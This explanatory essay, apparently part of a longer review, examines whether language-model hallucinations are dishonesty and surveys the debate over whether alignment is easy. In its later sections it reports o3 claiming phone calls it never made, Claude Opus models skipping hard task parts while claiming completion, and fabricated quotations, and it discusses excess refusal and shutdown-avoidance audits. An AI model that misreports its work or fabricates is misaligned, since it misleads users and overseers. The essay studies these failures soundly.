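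"Dishonest" may be the wrong word for a confident false answer even when the model has signals of its own uncertainty, because it may be failing to express them rather than hiding them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Drawing on several other studies, it calls this a readout failure, in which the signal exists but doesn't reach the output. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and the leading assistants may differ.

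Some errors don't fit either account. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists, then tested separately whether they knew the two facts that decided the question. In one setting, Claude knew both facts for 76% of the questions but still chose wrongly on 19% of those, and these cases made up 61% of its errors. Its error rate on the other questions works out to about 40%, so knowing the facts helped a great deal. For the models tested, at most 5.5% of errors came on questions where the model knew neither fact. When Claude knew both facts and still chose wrongly, it could state each one when asked but failed to combine them, which looks like poor reasoning rather than concealment.

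### How well models can separate right answers from wrong ones

Yona and colleagues think the optimistic calibration results hide a serious limit. A model that attached 60% confidence to every answer, and was right 60% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to withhold. That requires discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

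Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect signal would give 1. In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, values on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and withholds its least confident answers until the error rate falls to 5%.

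| Discrimination score | Right answers lost in reaching a 5% error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | less than 5% |

Developers seldom accept such losses, so their models keep answering. Some subjects may be easier. GPT-4 scored about 0.89 in Agrawal and colleagues' test of book and article titles. However, an assistant using their method would have to ask ten extra questions about each title before replying.

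Yona and colleagues also mention an attempt to train models to confess their errors. The training worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but not for hallucinations, and they conclude that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent. This supports the view that many fabrications are mistakes, but it conflicts with Alexander's claim that models show activity related to deception while they hallucinate. Both could be right about different errors, since researchers have found hallucinations with both high and low internal confidence.

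Yona and colleagues propose that a model state its uncertainty instead of withholding the answer. It should sound confident only if it would probably give the same answer when asked again, and hedge otherwise. They call this "faithful uncertainty". It doesn't eliminate wrong answers that a model would give every time, which they call "honest mistakes".

Several of the famous errors fail this test. Kalai and colleagues got three different dissertation titles from one chatbot, all stated confidently. Willison found that ChatGPT sometimes described the Varghese decision in detail and sometimes replied that it could find nothing. Riehl, who received ChatGPT's accusation against Walters, could not get it to repeat the claim the next day. Because these answers were unstable, a model that reported its uncertainty faithfully would have hedged, which could have prevented the errors whether or not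 one calls them dishonest. By contrast, GPT-4 named the same wrong authors for an invented textbook in all three sessions, which would count as an honest mistake.

### Caution without self-knowledge

Newer models decline more questions, but developers could get that result by training a model to be more cautious, without improving its ability to tell what it knows. Yona and colleagues argue that most gains on factual questions have come from models storing more facts, and that many claimed reductions in hallucination only avoid errors by giving up correct answers. They also warn that a model might learn a crude rule, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name.

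In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and answered 22% correctly, while the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly. If both models had the same stock of facts and gpt-5-thinking-mini had declined questions at random, its accuracy would have been about 12%. It gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers than o4-mini but less than 10% fewer correct ones. This rough comparison suggests that it was quite selective in declining questions it would have got wrong, at least on this test.

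The newer model's improvement doesn't prove that its self-knowledge is better. The older model may have had an equally good signal of its uncertainty and guessed anyway, in which case training changed only whether the model acted on that signal. The improvement would then look more like a gain in honesty, since the newer model would be admitting uncertainty that the older one had hidden.

Caution is not always so selective. In Li's test, Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have declined many questions that it could have answered. To distinguish better self-knowledge from added caution, Yona and colleagues recommend plotting how many right answers a model keeps at each error rate. A model with better self-knowledge keeps more right answers at the same error rate, whereas one that is only more cautious moves to a different point on the old curve.

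### The argument over whether alignment is proving easy

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso cites the good behaviour of assistants as evidence for the claim in the title. Many researchers expected reinforcement learning to produce deceptive systems, but as developers have used it to make models much smarter, the models have become better at following their developers' intentions. Garriga-Alonso adds that it is hard to make them dishonest by prompting alone, and that the best-known examples of deception come from tests whose instructions hint that the model should deceive.

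"My models lie to me every day," one commenter replied, giving the example of asking ChatGPT for quotations from a long scanned document. ChatGPT made them up, and when asked for genuine quotations, it made up more. Garriga-Alonso repeated the test with the same document. The free version replied at once that it couldn't read the file. A paid version gave a short quotation that was in the document but, when asked for a longer one, admitted that it couldn't read the file. In another run, a reasoning version gave two genuine quotations that it had found elsewhere on the internet, without mentioning that it couldn't read the document.

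Garriga-Alonso called this a reliability problem but conceded that hallucinations might be "misaligned lies" that are hard to remove. The commenter thought ChatGPT probably had information that it couldn't read the file and didn't say so. That is a stronger argument for dishonesty than most fabricated facts are, because the missing information was about the model's own work. But nobody in the discussion had access to the reasoning behind the original answer, so they couldn't determine whether it was dishonest.

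Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, makes a more measured case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved*. Leike was nervous in early 2025, partly because o3 "lies a lot". Over the following months, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then Opus 4.5 did better on Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Leike concludes that fairly simple training can correct bad behaviour, but calls the audits "very imperfect" and says the methods may fail once people can no longer understand what models do.

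These audits cover dangers such as a model harming people to avoid being shut down, so a good result is little evidence about whether a model invents references. Opus 4.5 did very well on Leike's measure, but about 30% of its claims and programming answers failed Fan and colleagues' checks even when it could search the web. A poorly supported citation is, as Leike could reply, a much less serious failure than sabotage, so the two results concern different things. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, treats them separately in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), arguing that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures but that dishonesty remains unsolved.

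Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, treat fabrication as an early warning. In *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, written in mid-2025, they consider a model that drafts a legal brief. Real briefs cite cases and never include "I don't actually know the relevant case law", so training on such text reinforces an invented citation more than an admission of ignorance, even though the user would prefer the admission. They don't claim that the model has a motive to deceive. They see a small gap between what the training produces and what people want, and expect such gaps to matter enormously in a more powerful system.

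The best reply is that later training can narrow the gap. The small GPT-5 models declined most of Li's obscure questions that they could not answer. A single added line also made the models in Moon's experiments abstain far more often, although Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that models go on hallucinating even when the prompt tells them to say "I don't know". Critics can answer that the habit returns easily, since one instruction never to abstain undid GPT-5-mini's improvement. Neither side's evidence shows how a much more capable system would behave.

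Other critics worry more about false reports of work than about invented facts. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes o3 claiming to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm how a coffee company makes its oatmeal. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who wrote that language models were "aligned by default" but that agents trained with reinforcement learning cheat by default. If Todd is right, an assistant could get better at answering short factual questions while becoming less trustworthy on long tasks.

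In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports this kind of problem in newer models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt found that they skipped difficult parts of large tasks and then claimed to have finished. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually admitted that they had not. Greenblatt suspects that training rewards models for work that looks successful when graders can't easily tell whether it is. This explanation extends Kalai and colleagues' argument, which was about guessing on test questions, to whole projects.

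Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, but would consider a colleague who behaved like them "pathologically dishonest". In the discussion under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company replied that current models do not scheme against their developers and generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt largely agreed, but they still disagree about how much the lesser failures matter. Users who don't think to ask about mistakes get little benefit from a model that admits them only when asked directly.

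Another commenter thought that many of these failures are partly alignment problems and partly capability problems. More capable models should fabricate less if the cause is missing facts or bad reasoning, but they may just become more convincing if the cause is training that rewards looking successful. Greenblatt expected the problems to shrink on tasks that people can check, with about a 70% chance of a large reduction within a year, but thought that similar ones would very likely persist on tasks that even experts find hard to judge.
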